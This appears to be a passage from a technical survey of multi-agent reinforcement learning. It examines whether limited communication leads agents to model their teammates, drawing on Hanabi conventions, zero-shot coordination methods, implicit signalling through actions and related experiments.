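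But a team can also get a lot out of a hint without any such reasoning. HatBot, a hand-written program for five players, recommends that each teammate play or discard a particular one of their four cards, and it numbers the eight possible recommendations. It adds the numbers for its four teammates, divides by eight, and uses the remainder to choose one of eight kinds of hint (colour or rank, to one of four teammates). Each teammate can see the other hands, so it works out the other three recommendations and subtracts them from the hint's number to find its own. If the hint stands for 1 and the others' recommendations add up to 5, for example, its own must be 4, because $5 + 4 = 9$ leaves a remainder of 1.

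WTFWThat, a program that uses a similar code to describe cards, averaged 24.89 points with five players. The best learned agent in Bard and colleagues' five-player tests averaged 16.80. A team with private information and tight limits on communication can therefore play excellently by using a good enough code instead of reasoning about intentions.

Learned agents also develop codes, but each training run tends to produce a different one. One of Bard and colleagues' recurrent agents used colour hints to tell its partner that its fourth card was probably safe to discard. Another used different colours to indicate which card to play. The ten best such agents all scored at least 20 in the two-player game when paired with copies of themselves, but they scored far less with each other, in some cases almost nothing.

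### What memoryless play rules out

Tessera and colleagues found that memoryless agents did almost as well as recurrent ones in two-player Hanabi. They repeated the comparison in a larger audit, *Probing Dec-POMDP Reasoning in Cooperative MARL* (Tessera, Hinckeldey and colleagues, 2026), where recurrent agents scored only 0.279 points higher, a difference that wasn't statistically significant.

This result counts against a partner model that needs memory of its own, such as a record of what the partner chose *not* to hint several turns ago, but not against one that the agent can work out from what is currently in view. The standard software for Hanabi experiments gives agents a running record of what hints have revealed about each card, which Bard and colleagues say "removes the memory task". The agents in the 2025 comparison also saw the whole discard pile. A memoryless agent can combine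 this information with a rule in its weights, such as "if my partner has just pointed out this card, it is playable".

The training algorithm may also explain the tie. Tessera and colleagues say the two algorithms they tested fail to make good use of recurrent networks in Hanabi, so the tie doesn't show that memory is useless in the game.

In *Theory of Mind for Deep Reinforcement Learning in Hanabi*, Fuchs, Chadwick and colleagues (2021) gave agents an estimate of what each partner believed about its own cards. With the estimate alone, agents scored no higher than the baseline. They beat it only when they also earned a bonus for hints that made those beliefs more accurate.

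Memory is often unnecessary elsewhere too. In the 2026 audit of 37 scenarios from several popular benchmarks, the agents' actions depended to some extent on their history in every scenario, but memory significantly improved the reward in only 16.

- In simulated combat (SMAX), memory helped in all 12 scenarios.
- In MABrax, where separate agents control parts of one robot's body, it helped in one of five. The 2025 paper found that even blind agents earned a non-trivial reward in some of these tasks.
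- In Overcooked, it helped in none of 16 kitchens. Mon-Williams and colleagues' cooks did benefit from memory, but their partners varied, while the agents in the audit had trained together.

One part of the audit seems to support the causal claim. Tessera and colleagues compared three simple tasks and measured how much an agent's memory helped predict its next action when its current observation was already known. This measure was lowest in a task with a wide channel (10 numbers per message), higher in one with a narrow channel (three numbers per message) and highest in one with no channel. They conclude that information bottlenecks shape how agents coordinate.

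But the tasks differ in much more than their channels. In the wide-channel task, two agents move and see each other's goals. In the narrow-channel task, a stationary speaker guides a listener, and in the task without messages, the agents spread out to cover landmarks. Any of these differences could have produced the ordering. The benefit of memory to the team's reward also follows a different order, largest with the narrow channel and smallest without a channel, though rewards from different tasks are hard to compare.

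They also report a measure of "private information flow", which was highest in the task without messages. It estimates how much A's history helps predict B's action once we know B's history. For agents that act only on their own histories, the true value is zero, because nothing else can influence B's choice. Any positive estimate must come from an incomplete record of B's history or from estimation error, so this measure can't show that B has inferred anything about A.

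### Training agents for partners they have not met

One way to keep agents from relying on arbitrary conventions is to train them so that such conventions are useless. The goal, called zero-shot coordination, is for agents from separate training runs to work well together the first time they are paired.

*"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Hu, Lerer and colleagues, 2020) uses a game with ten levers to illustrate the problem. Two strangers each pull a lever, and they score only if they pull the same one. Nine of the levers are worth 1 point and the tenth is worth 0.9. Agents that train together settle on one of the nine, but nothing distinguishes those nine from each other, so agents from separate training runs match only one time in nine and average 0.11 points. If they both pulled the tenth lever instead, they would score 0.9 every time.

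Their method, other-play, finds the odd lever by relabelling the game at random for each partner during training:

$$\max_\pi \; \mathbb{E}_{\phi \sim \Phi}\, J\big(\pi^1, \phi(\pi^2)\big).$$

$J$ is the team's expected reward, and $\Phi$ is the set of relabellings that leave the game unchanged. In Hanabi, these relabellings swap colours. An agent can't learn that "blue" means "discard your fourth card" if the colour its partner calls blue may be the one it calls green.

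Agents trained with SAD, a strong self-play method, averaged 23.97 points when they played with themselves but 2.52 when they played with agents from other training runs. Adding other-play raised their average with agents from other runs to 15.32. Also training the agents to predict whether each card was playable raised that average to 17.65 without other-play and 22.07 with it. In a small trial, 20 people averaged 15.75 points with an other-play agent and 9.15 with a self-play agent.

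Other-play removes only conventions that depend on labels. One agent still used every colour hint to mean "play your fifth card", a rule that works however the colours are swapped. Treutlein, Dennis and colleagues (2021), in *A New Formalism, Method and Open Issues for Zero-Shot Coordination*, found that separate runs may also choose incompatible policies if several are equally good by other-play's standard. They prove that adding a tie-breaking rule solves the formal problem, but point out that zero-shot coordination was supposed to prevent arbitrary tie-breaking.

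Hu, Lerer and colleagues (2021), in *Off-Belief Learning*, instead control what agents read into each other's actions. An agent chooses its move as though everyone had followed a fixed policy $\pi_0$ until now and will follow the new policy $\pi_1$ from now on. It values its position at

$$\sum_{w} P(w \mid h, \pi_0)\, V^{\pi_1}(w).$$

Here $h$ is what the agent has seen and done, and $w$ is one way the game may actually have gone. $P(w \mid h, \pi_0)$ is the probability of $w$, given $h$, if everyone had been following $\pi_0$, and $V^{\pi_1}(w)$ is the team's expected reward from that point under $\pi_1$. At level 1, $\pi_0$ acts at random. A random player doesn't choose its hints for a reason, so a hint that a card is green means only that it is green. At level 2, $\pi_0$ is the level-1 policy, so the agent assumes that its partner shares useful facts. Each higher level likewise uses the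 policy from the level below as $\pi_0$.

In one toy game, Alice can see whether a pet is a cat or a dog, and Bob has to guess. The team gains 10 points if he is right and loses 10 if he is wrong. Alice can signal with a light without losing points, or give up 5 points to remove a barrier so that Bob can see the pet himself. Self-play agents use the light, but agents from separate training runs can give different meanings to "on", so mixed pairs score either 10 or −10. At level 1, off-belief agents remove the barrier and always score 5.

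The table gives average scores in two-player Hanabi. The last column is for games with an agent that imitates human players.

| Training | With itself | With another run | With the human imitator |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAD (self-play) | 23.97 | 2.52 | 0.83 |
| Other-play | 24.14 | 21.77 | 8.55 |
| Off-belief, level 1 | 20.92 | 20.85 | 13.56 |
| Off-belief, level 2 | 23.41 | 23.24 | 16.03 |
| Off-belief, level 4 | 24.10 | 23.76 | 16.76 |

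The SAD agents had different networks, so their scores aren't strictly comparable. Level-1 agents average nearly 21 points without inferring anything from their partners' choices, although they anticipate how a partner will use a hint. Going from level 1 to level 4 adds about three points. Reading a partner's intentions therefore improves Hanabi scores by a fairly small amount, at least for agents trained this way.

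### Locating conventions in 2025 and 2026

More recent work tests agents with people or with substitutes for them. *Ad-Hoc Human-AI Coordination Challenge* (2025) provides artificial partners trained on more than 100,000 human games of Hanabi. *Is Inter-Seed Cross-Play Enough?* (2026) asks whether the standard test, which pairs agents from different runs of the same program, captures how robust a method is to details of its implementation.

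A low score with an unfamiliar partner shows that agents had a convention but doesn't show what it was. *The Convention Gap* (2026) introduces a more direct measure. For each card that a player plays, a program calculates the exact probability that the play will fail, given only the literal content of the hints and the cards in view. The convention gap is this predicted failure rate minus the actual one. If 30% of plays should fail given the literal information and only 5% do, the gap is 25 percentage points.

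Fukushima and Puphal report a gap of 1.57 points for level-1 off-belief agents, 21.68 for level-5 agents and 26.16 for people on a site whose community teaches its own conventions. The level-5 agents scored higher on average than these people, so a larger gap doesn't mean better play. A larger gap also doesn't prove that there is a convention, because a partner that tends to hint playable cards produces one too.

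For level 5, 40.4% of plays came immediately after the partner had given a colour hint about the card, and the gap on those plays was 40.3 points. Those plays account for about 16 points of the overall 21.7-point gap, or three quarters. Most of what these agents gain beyond literal meaning therefore comes from a hint given one move earlier. A memoryless agent can use such a hint if its observation includes the partner's last move.

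People had their largest advantage in plays like the finesse, where a hint points to a card other than those it names. After colour hints of this kind, the gap was 61.3 points for people and 13.7 for level-5 agents, though such plays were rare for both. No agent had learned to use these hints nearly as well as people.

Fukushima and Puphal also prevented agents from playing a card in situations with a large gap. Blocking plays in one situation lowered the score little more than blocking equally frequent plays at random, because the agents partly made up for it in other situations. Blocking plays in several situations at once lowered the score by 1.84 points, compared with a total of 0.77 points when each was blocked separately. Blocking a single convention can therefore make it look unimportant when the agents merely have a substitute.

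Hanabi would also allow a direct test of the channel. Researchers could train separate teams with four, eight or 16 hint tokens and compare their convention gaps. If scarce messages make agents read more into each hint, the gap should shrink as tokens become plentiful. (It might not vanish, because a hint also uses up a turn.)

Explicitly modeling a partner may help an agent cooperate with people, but the evidence is hard to interpret. *Reinforcement Learning on Human Decision Models for Uniquely Collaborative AI Teammates* (Kantack, 2021) describes a contest with 21 human players in which the winning agent averaged 16.5 points, about four more than an off-belief entry. The winner estimated what its teammate knew and would do next, but it had also trained with an imitation of a human player and followed a common human convention, so its score can't be attributed to the partner model alone.

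### Whether a convention is itself a model

A defender of the causal claim can reply that conventions are partner models. An agent that always predicts "my neighbour will play 2" has correct information about its neighbour's policy and uses it to choose actions. Training stored that information in the agent's weights rather than in its memory. The definition of a partner model used here, taken literally, covers this case because it includes information about a partner's policy.

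Theory gives this reply some support. The optimal sender relied on knowing the receiver's policy, which a trained agent would have to hold in its weights. SmartBot, another hand-written Hanabi program, also depends on knowing its partners' policy. It does model their knowledge, by tracking what everyone publicly knows about the cards, and uses this to reason about what they will do. But the model depends on a convention, because SmartBot assumes that all its teammates follow its own rules. With a different kind of teammate, it can conclude that one of its cards has no possible value. When Bard and colleagues tried pairing it with a learned agent, it crashed.

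However, if information about a partner stored in the weights were enough to count as a model, the claim that communication limits cause modeling would be untestable, because every team that trains together successfully adapts its weights to its members' policies, whether its channel is wide or narrow. The information must therefore change when the partner's hidden state or policy changes, even though the weights stay the same. "Always predict 2" fails this requirement, but the recurrent agents that worked out a partner's starting offset appear to meet it.

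A Hanabi agent that reads "red" as "playable" is harder to classify, because its belief changes with each hint and the hint depends on what its partner can see. But if the two agents fixed this meaning in training, the hint is a compressed message that carries more information than its literal content, and the receiver only decodes it. The agent would be modeling its partner if it could tell from the partner's play that this partner uses "red" differently, and adjust. Bard and colleagues suggested a test of this kind, in which an agent watches ten of its future teammates' games before joining them. Hu and colleagues point out that people often adapt to each other within a game, and that off-belief learning doesn't capture this.

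## Experiments in which actions take the place of messages

Fixed conventions let a team manage without information that its members can't exchange. But agents that can't send messages may still convey that information through their ordinary actions if they can see each other. In Piriyajitakonkij and colleagues' grid game, seeing each other did help the agents without messages. An agent that watches its partner has to interpret what it sees, so signalling by action looks like a promising place to find partner models caused by the lack of a message channel.

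### How an action reveals a goal

Suppose B knows A's policy, $\pi_A(a \mid g)$, which gives the probability that A takes action $a$ when its goal is $g$. When B sees the action, Bayes' rule gives the probability of each goal:

$$P(g \mid a) = \frac{P(g)\,\pi_A(a \mid g)}{\sum_{g'} P(g')\,\pi_A(a \mid g')}.$$

In the corridor game, let A always take its own short corridor, which leaves B to keep out of the way. As A crosses the hall, it leans towards its goal 70% of the time and the other way 30% of the time. B sees A lean left. Both goals were equally likely beforehand, so

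$$P(\text{left} \mid \text{lean left}) = \frac{0.5 \times 0.7}{0.5 \times 0.7 + 0.5 \times 0.3} = 0.7.$$

B's best response is to go right, even if its own short corridor is on the left. The team averages 1.5 points if B reads A correctly and loses a point in a jam if B doesn't. If B is correct with probability $p$, the average is $1.5p - (1-p) = 2.5p - 1$, or 0.75 points here. The rule "A left, B right" earns 1 point with no inference, so watching A earns more only if $p$ is above 0.8.

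A can make its lean more informative by taking a wider path. Suppose the lost time lowers the team's score by 0.2 points, but A now leans towards its goal 95% of the time.

| Behaviour | B reads A correctly | Points before the detour | Points after it |
|---|---|---|---|
| A walks normally | 70% | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| "A left, B right" | – | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| A takes the wider path | 95% | 1.375 | 1.175 |

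The detour beats the normal walk at any price below 0.625 points, and beats the fixed rule below 0.375.

B can do this without holding a belief about A's goal. When $p$ is 0.6 or higher, B's best response is always to take the corridor that A leans away from. If B has learned only this rule, it gets exactly as much reward as it would by applying Bayes' rule. B's response has to fit A's policy, but training can produce that fit without B ever representing A's goal.

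### Signalling with no model of the observer

A can also learn to signal without a model of B. Strouse, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2018), in *Learning to Share and Hide Intentions using Information Regularization*, train an actor called Alice entirely alone. She maximises

$$\mathbb{E}[r] + \beta\, I(A; G \mid S),$$

where $r$ is her own reward and $I(A;G \mid S)$ is the information that her action $A$ gives about her goal $G$ in state $S$. This information equals the average divergence between what Alice does when she has a particular goal and what she does averaged over all her goals, which Strouse and colleagues liken to a habit. A positive $\beta$ pays her to depart from the habit in ways that reveal the goal. A negative $\beta$ teaches her to hide it.

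In the corridor game, a normal lean carries 0.12 bits about A's goal, and a lean on the wider path carries 0.71 bits. If $\beta$ is above about 0.34 points per bit, the extra information is worth more to A than the 0.2 points it loses by taking the wider path. Strouse and colleagues report that an observer, Bob, earned more reward in two simple games when Alice had learned to share her goal.

Alice would take the detour even if Bob were facing the other way, because the designer chose $\beta$ and nothing in her training depends on him. The bonus also doesn't guarantee that he understands her. Strouse and colleagues point out that an observer can infer at most the information in her actions, and a simple observer may infer much less. Informative behaviour is therefore weak evidence that an actor models anyone.

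### Policy Belief Learning

Tian, Zou and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to Communicate Implicitly by Actions*, give agents an explicit belief about the partner and reward them for improving the partner's belief. Their method, Policy Belief Learning, has two networks. The belief module estimates the partner's private information from the public history, which includes the partner's actions. The policy module chooses an action based on this estimate and what the agent can see.

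Training starts with a policy that ignores the partner. The researchers then alternate between two steps. They let the current policy play against itself and train the belief module on the results, using the true private information as the answer. Then they hold the belief module fixed and improve the policy with the reward $r_e + \alpha r_c$, where $r_e$ comes from the game and

$$r_c = \mathrm{KL}(x \,\|\, b^{*}) - \mathrm{KL}(x \,\|\, b_{t+1}).$$

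Here $x$ is the actor's true private information, $b_{t+1}$ is the partner's belief after seeing the action, and $b^{*}$ is the partner's most accurate belief so far. KL measures how far a belief is from the truth. If $x$ is a single goal, $r_c = \ln(b_{t+1}(x)/b^{*}(x))$, so raising the partner's belief in the true goal from 0.5 to 0.95 gives the actor a bonus of $\ln 1.9 = 0.64$. The bonus is positive only if the action leaves the partner better informed than at any earlier point in the game.

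The largest test was bidding in contract bridge, with opponents who always passed. Two partners each hold 13 cards that the other can't see, and take turns to bid. A bid both describes the hand and proposes a contract, and each new bid must be higher than the last. A player who bids only to inform its partner therefore risks committing the pair to a contract they can't fulfil.

On average, the trained partners understood each other's bids well. Bridge players measure a hand in high-card points (four for an ace, three for a king, two for a queen and one for a jack). Agents that opened with one spade held an average of 4.5 points in spades, and their partners' belief modules estimated 4.6.

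Tian and colleagues also trained players without parts of the method, in six runs each, and tested them on 30,000 deals. Players without a belief module, who bid without regard to a partner, learned quickly but soon stopped improving, and the full method overtook them after about 400 training iterations. Players with a belief module but no bonus did better, but improved more slowly later in training than players with both. Because the players without a belief module ignored their partners, this comparison doesn't show whether a belief module is better than simply learning how to respond to each bid.

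The designers built the belief module in and trained it on the partner's actual cards, so their experiment can't show that closing a channel causes such a module to form. A smaller experiment, Silent Guide, is more informative on this point. One agent, the Guide, knows which of three landmarks is the goal, and another, the Listener, has to reach it. Both lose reward in proportion to the Listener's distance from the goal, and the Guide can't send messages. With the bonus, the Guide learned to walk to the goal and the Listener learned to follow. Without it, the Guide's movements gave the Listener no information about the goal, and the Listener learned to ignore them and wait in the middle of the landmarks.

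The pair without the bonus had a shared reward, private information, no communication channel and a clear view of each other, and the Listener had a ready-made belief module. But reward alone produced neither signalling nor inference, probably because each agent needed the other to change first. Walking to the goal gains the Guide nothing while the Listener ignores it, and the Listener gains nothing by watching a Guide that wanders. Talli and colleagues proved that a sender and receiver can get stuck in much the same way.

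Tian and colleagues also paired a trained Guide with a Listener that had no belief module, and the two could still work together. The signalling depended on modeling the Listener during the Guide's training, but the Listener itself needed only a simple rule, "go where the Guide goes."

### Turning harmless actions into a code

Wang, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Learning to Communicate Through Implicit Communication Channels*, drop the belief module. They identify "scouting actions" (such as hints in Hanabi), which mainly reveal information and affect the state of the game either not at all or always in the same way. The team learns one thing from what such an action reveals and another from the agent's choice of that action over the others.

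Their method, the Implicit Channel Protocol, uses the choice of scouting action as a code. All the agents share a mapping $\mathcal{P}$ from messages to scouting actions. An agent sends message $m$ by taking the action $u = \mathcal{P}(m)$, and any observer recovers the message as $m = \mathcal{P}^{-1}(u)$. In terms of Bayes' rule, each action has probability one under a single message and zero under the rest, so the observer only needs to look up the message. The mapping can be random from the start, with agents learning what to send through it. Alternatively, agents can first train with an ordinary channel, and the researchers then convert the agents' messages into actions.

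In one of the test games, an agent's choice of hint can carry more information than the hint itself. Three agents each have a digit from 0 to 9 that only the others can see. Each digit is drawn with seven segments, as on a calculator display, and a hint reveals whether one segment of another agent's digit is on or off, which is at most one bit. But each agent has 14 hints to choose from, so the choice can carry up to $\log_2 14 \approx 3.8$ bits.

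Agents using the protocol finished in 8.63 steps on average, compared with about 12.4 for agents trained without it. Three of those steps are the agents' guesses, so the protocol cut hints from about 9.4 to 5.6. In a grid world where four agents had to find their own hidden goals, it raised the score to 2.17 times that of the baselines. In four-player Hanabi, a version that used the same remainder trick as HatBot averaged 24.91 points, although Wang and colleagues selected the best of more than three runs. In the versions with a random mapping, training signals could also flow from the receiver back to the sender, as in DIAL. The agents trained without the protocol did not get these signals, so part of the gain may have come from easier training.

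These agents exchange a lot of information without modeling one another, and a partner with a different mapping would misread every message. The results also complicate any experiment that tests the causal claim by removing the message channel but leaving agents with harmless, visible actions. The agents may communicate through those actions instead, and a researcher who counts only explicit messages would record a limit of zero bits for a team that exchanges nearly four per step.

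### Robots that take turns to speak and listen

In the code above, only some actions carry messages. *Learning from My Partner's Actions* (Losey, Li and colleagues, 2019) studies two robots carrying a table, a task in which every movement is part of the job. Each robot sees half of the obstacles. If one robot pushes the table sideways, the other could conclude that there is an obstacle it can't see. But the push might also be a reaction to something the other robot did. If each robot interprets its partner's actions as responses to its own, the reasoning never ends.

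Losey and colleagues end the regress by assigning roles. A speaker acts only on its own observations, while a listener assumes that its partner is a speaker and infers what the partner saw from how it moves. In their simulation, the goal attracts each robot and obstacles repel it, according to a formula that both robots know. The listener subtracts the pull of the goal from the speaker's velocity, then solves for the position of a single obstacle that would explain the remainder.

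The table gives the share of 1,000 random environments in which the robots reached the goal, when all obstacles had the same known size.

| Obstacles | Swap roles every step | Every 4 steps | Every 16 steps | Fixed speaker and listener | Two speakers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 99.5% | 91.4% | 82.7% | 87.2% | 75.7% |
| 4 | 98.2% | 78.6% | 65.6% | 73.5% | 54.5% |
| 8 | 92.4% | 58.6% | 43.4% | 53.9% | 30.5% |

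Even keeping one agent as the listener throughout helped a lot, because when both agents speak, neither learns about the other's obstacles. Swapping roles only every 16 steps was worse than never swapping.

The researchers also tested teams that sent explicit messages giving the nearest obstacle's position and shape, at the same intervals. When obstacles had a known size, these teams did almost exactly as well as the teams that swapped roles, because a two-dimensional movement can convey a two-dimensional position. When obstacles varied in size, one movement could no longer convey all the information, and the teams that sent messages did slightly better at every interval.

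Noise hurt the robots more than Losey and colleagues suggest when they call the roles robust to it. With eight obstacles and 0.1% noise in each robot's view of its partner's movement, robots that swapped roles every step succeeded 73.8% of the time, compared with 90.4% for teams with equally noisy messages at every step. The researchers explain that working backwards from a movement magnifies small errors.

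They also derive how much a speaker should give up to be understood. Suppose that the ideal policy for a team with full information is partly random, as when a robot should sometimes pass an obstacle on the left and sometimes on the right. Randomness makes the speaker harder to read. In a simple linear model, the best variance for the speaker's actions, $\sigma_1^2$, satisfies

$$\frac{1}{\sigma_1^2} = \frac{1}{w_1^2} + \left(\frac{K_{21}}{K_{11}\,w_2}\right)^2.$$

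Here $w_1^2$ and $w_2^2$ are the ideal variances for the speaker and listener. $K_{11}$ is how strongly the speaker's action depends on what it sees, and $K_{21}$ is how strongly the listener's ideal action depends on the same thing. If all four are 1, the speaker should halve its variance. If the listener has no use for what the speaker sees, $K_{21}$ is zero and the speaker should keep its ideal variance. As with A's detour, the right amount of signalling depends on what the partner would do with the information.

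The listener has a partner model, because it uses its partner's behaviour to estimate something hidden and acts on that estimate. But nothing in this system learns. The designers wrote the speaker's policy and gave it to the listener, so the study shows how much a partner model can help a team without a communication channel, but not whether training would produce one.

### Pursuers that can all see one another

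Grupen, Lee and Selman (2020), in *Low-Bandwidth Communication Emerges Naturally in Multi-Agent Learning Systems*, look for signalling that nobody designed. Three predators chase one prey on a plane whose opposite edges join, so the prey can't run away for ever. The prey follows a fixed rule that steers it towards the widest gap between predators. Each predator learns separately from a shared reward for a capture. The predators start faster than the prey and are gradually slowed during training to 60% of its speed, which is too slow to catch it by chasing it directly.

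Once the predators were slower than the prey, learned predators caught it far more often than predators using a hand-written encircling strategy called the pincer. They also did better than learned predators that couldn't see their teammates. In recordings, the predators that could see their teammates seemed to adjust to one another's movements, and occasionally one moved away from the prey to keep the formation intact. Grupen and colleagues interpret this as low-bandwidth communication but acknowledge that the evidence is only qualitative.

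However, predators with full sight see the positions of the prey and of one another, so none has private information to signal except what it will do next. A predator can learn "if my teammate is on the left, go right" as a direct response to a visible position, and so coordinate without messages or a model of its partner.

The follow-up tries to measure the signalling. Grupen, Lee and Selman (2021), in *Multi-Agent Curricula and Emergent Implicit Signaling*, calculate the mutual information between one pursuer's action and a teammate's action one step later. Pursuers trained with their improved method reached 0.375 bits per step, while no comparison team exceeded 0.15. They could also catch an evader that was twice as fast as they were. (The pincer now counts as a strategy with implicit communication, whereas the 2020 paper used it as an example of a strategy without any, which suggests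 how loose the term is.)

When pursuers couldn't see their teammates, they learned a convention of fixed roles, each closing in from the same angle every time. This worked until they became clearly slower than the evader.

Grupen and colleagues themselves report a flaw in the information measure. Pursuers that ran straight at the evader and ignored their teammates scored slightly higher when they were very slow, an effect the researchers call phantom coordination. All three pursuers react to the same evader, so their actions are related even though none directly influences another. A better measure would be to move one pursuer, leave the evader and everyone else in place, and see whether a teammate changes course. Pursuers that ignore each other would score zero, but a positive result would show only that a pursuer reacts to where its teammate is.

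### Telling a reflex from a model

The corridor game suggests several tests that could separate an agent that infers its partner's goal from one with a well-fitted reflex.

One test is to give A another reason for its action. A box on the right of the hall forces A to lean left whatever its goal is. B then can't infer A's goal from the lean, so its best option is to follow its own goal, for an average of 0.5 points. If B has the reflex, it still goes right and averages 0.25. For the test to be fair, B should know from its own walks how boxes get in the way, but shouldn't have practised with a partner that had to avoid one.

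Researchers could also change A's policy by pairing B with a partner that leans *away* from its goal 95% of the time. The reflex then keeps losing the team 0.875 points per round. If B's memory carries over between rounds, a B that models its partner should work out the new habit and recover.

A third possibility is to change what B needs the information for. B is told whether to avoid A or meet it only after A has leaned and disappeared from view. B can do either if it has stored "A is going left", but if it has stored "go right" instead, it will be wrong when it has to meet A. Because B has to keep the clue in memory, a probe and an intervention on that memory would also be worth trying.

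A has to be tested separately, by covering B's camera and letting A see that it is covered. If A takes the wider path because of what B will learn from it, A should then stop taking it and save the team 0.2 points, whereas an actor like Alice would keep taking it.

To test whether the closed channel matters, researchers could train some teams in which A can tell B its corridor and others in which it can't, with B able to watch A in both. They could then close the channel for every team and put the box in the hall. If B discounts the lean that the box forces on A only in the teams trained without messages, then B learned to infer A's goal because it trained without them.

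## Comparisons of agents built with and without a model of their teammates

Several groups have built partner models into agents and measured how much the models increase reward or reduce the number of messages. Because these comparisons test the effects of having a partner model, they can show that one is useful but not that limited communication would lead agents to develop one.

For the causal claim to hold, the model must also be worth more when the channel is narrower. Let $J(1,c)$ be the average reward of a team with a partner model and a channel of width $c$, and $J(0,c)$ the average reward without the model. The model is then worth

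$$V(c) = J(1,c) - J(0,c).$$

In the corridor game where B can watch A cross the hall, a team with a full channel averages 1.5 points whether or not B models A, so $V = 0$. With no channel, the team still gets 1.5 points if B reads A's drift correctly, but only 1 if it follows the rule "A left, B right", so $V = 0.5$. If B can't see A either, $V$ is zero again. Researchers need four kinds of team to compare $V$ at two channel widths, but they usually train only two or three.

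### Messages that fade out during training

*From Explicit Communication to Tacit Cooperation* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2023) presents TACO, a training method inspired by the way sports teams talk less as the players get to know each other. Its agents share information at the start of training and gradually lose access to it, while each learns to reconstruct what it used to receive.

1. Each agent $i$ has a recurrent state $h_i$ that summarises its own observations and actions.
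2. An attention mechanism combines the teammates' states into the information that agent $i$ receives, $v_i = \sum_{j \neq i} w_{ij} h_j$. The weights $w_{ij}$ add up to one, and they are larger for teammates whose states are more relevant to agent $i$.
3. A small network tries to reconstruct $v_i$ from $h_i$ alone. Its output is $\hat v_i$.
4. The agent chooses its action using $h_i$ and a mixture of the two:

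$$\bar v_i = \alpha \hat v_i + (1-\alpha)\, v_i.$$

The share $\alpha$ rises steadily from 0 to 1 during training. The agents act on real messages early on, but by the end each acts only on its own reconstruction and the team sends no messages.

Training minimises two losses at once. The first comes from QMIX, a standard method in which each agent estimates the value of its own actions and a further network combines these estimates into a value for the team, $Q_{\text{tot}}$. The loss compares that value with the reward $r$ the team received plus the discounted value of its best next move:

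$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{TD}} = \left(Q_{\text{tot}} - r - \gamma \max Q'_{\text{tot}}\right)^2.$$

The second loss, $\mathcal{L}_{\text{Rec}}$, is the mean squared difference between $v_i$ and $\hat v_i$, averaged over the agents. The total loss is $\mathcal{L}_{\text{TD}} + \beta \mathcal{L}_{\text{Rec}}$, with $\beta$ set to 3 or 5.

Li and colleagues chose attention after a preliminary test on one StarCraft II map, where each agent controls one unit in a battle and sees only its surroundings. Giving QMIX agents the full state of the battle didn't help, and an average of their teammates' states helped only a little. The attention-weighted sum helped a lot and was also the easiest of the three to reconstruct from an agent's own history.

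The main tests compared TACO with a QMIX team that kept using the same kind of attention messages. On two of the easier StarCraft maps, messages made little difference. On the four hardest, ordinary QMIX did poorly, while TACO matched or beat the communicating team. TACO also beat that team on all three maps of a newer version of the benchmark that randomises where units start. In three attacking exercises from a football simulator, adding TACO improved both QMIX and a simpler method, and the silent teams again did better than the communicating ones. The results are learning curves from four random seeds, without a table of win rates, so the size of the advantage is hard to judge.

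It is odd for a silent team to beat one that communicates. The reconstruction $\hat v_i$ depends only on $h_i$, so by the data-processing inequality it can't contain any information about the teammates that $h_i$ lacks. Without messages, a TACO agent therefore has no more information to act on than an ordinary QMIX agent. Its advantage must come from training, where the reconstruction loss gave its network a learning signal besides the reward. Li and colleagues also credit that loss for the wins over the communicating team. These results suggest that learning to predict teammates is useful without messages. Testing whether it is *more* useful without them would require a team that trains the reconstruction and keeps its messages during the test.

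The reconstruction loss trains the shared information $v_i$ as well as $\hat v_i$, so it also changes what the agents are trying to reconstruct. Suppose A's state includes a number that is 0 if its goal is left and 1 if it is right, and B has no evidence about the goal. B's best guess is 0.5, with a squared error of 0.25. If A's network rescales the number to 0 or 0.1, B's best guess is 0.05 and the squared error falls to 0.0025, although B knows no more about A's goal than before. A's network could also drop the goal from its state, which would reduce the error to zero.

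At first the task loss works against this, because B's actions depend on what it receives. But $v_i$ enters the mixture with weight $1-\alpha$, so the task loss's effect on it through the mixture shrinks in the same proportion. Once $\alpha$ reaches 1, only the reconstruction loss shapes the attention weights. A small reconstruction error is therefore weak evidence that agents infer anything hidden about each other. The plots in which Li and colleagues show $v_i$ and $\hat v_i$ forming similar clouds on one map are weak evidence for the same reason. Probing for a particular fact about a teammate would avoid the problem, because training can't make the fact easier to predict.

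Some of their other results are consistent with this concern. On one map, teams did better when the shared information had fewer dimensions, which the researchers think made it easier to reconstruct. They also warn that the method may fail when teammates' histories are unrelated, as they would be if B couldn't see A at all.

TACO narrows a channel during training, which few studies of partner models do. But its agents start learning to reconstruct at the first training step, while they still receive full messages, so they do it because of the training loss rather than the narrowing. Agents in a variant called TACO-Leap trained with full messages throughout and learned less well than agents whose messages faded. To test whether narrowing the channel leads agents to model their teammates, researchers could keep the fading and set $\beta$ to zero. If agents then held information about their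 teammates that they didn't hold with the channel open, the fading would be the likely cause.

### Asking only the teammates who matter

Other designers use information about teammates to save messages instead of replacing them. Ding, Huang and Lu (2020), in *Learning Individually Inferred Communication for Multi-Agent Cooperation*, describe I2C, in which an agent asks a visible teammate for its observation only if that teammate is likely to affect its decision. During training, a critic that sees everything measures the influence of agent $j$ on agent $i$:

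$$\mathcal{I}_i^j = \mathrm{KL}\big(P(a_i \mid a_{-i}, o)\,\big\|\,P(a_i \mid a_{-ij}, o)\big).$$

The first distribution gives the best choices for agent $i$ when it takes everyone's actions into account, and the second leaves out agent $j$.

Suppose that in the corridor game the left corridor is shorter for both agents, and A takes it, so B must go right. If B ignored A's action, the critic would give B's two options equal value, since the team scores one point whichever agent gives way. Taking A's action into account raises B's probability of going right from 50% to nearly 100%, an influence of about one bit. If the left corridor is shorter for A and the right is shorter for B, B goes right whether or not it considers A, and the influence is close to zero.

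A small network then learns to predict from B's own observation whether A's influence will exceed a threshold. B can't see A's goal, so in this game it could learn only that A matters half the time. An I2C agent thus learns which teammates matter to it but not their goals, which it has to request. An added loss comes closer to producing a partner model. It pushes each agent towards the choices it would make if it knew its teammates' actions, which encourages it to infer those actions from the observations they send.

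In one task, seven agents had to spread out over seven landmarks without colliding.

| Whom agents ask | Reward | Landmarks occupied |
|---|---|---|
| Teammates that I2C selects | −0.73 | 6.13 |
| The same, without the added loss | −0.77 | 5.85 |
| Every visible teammate | −1.08 | 4.69 |
| Random visible teammates | −1.30 | 4.79 |
| Nobody | −1.26 | 4.25 |

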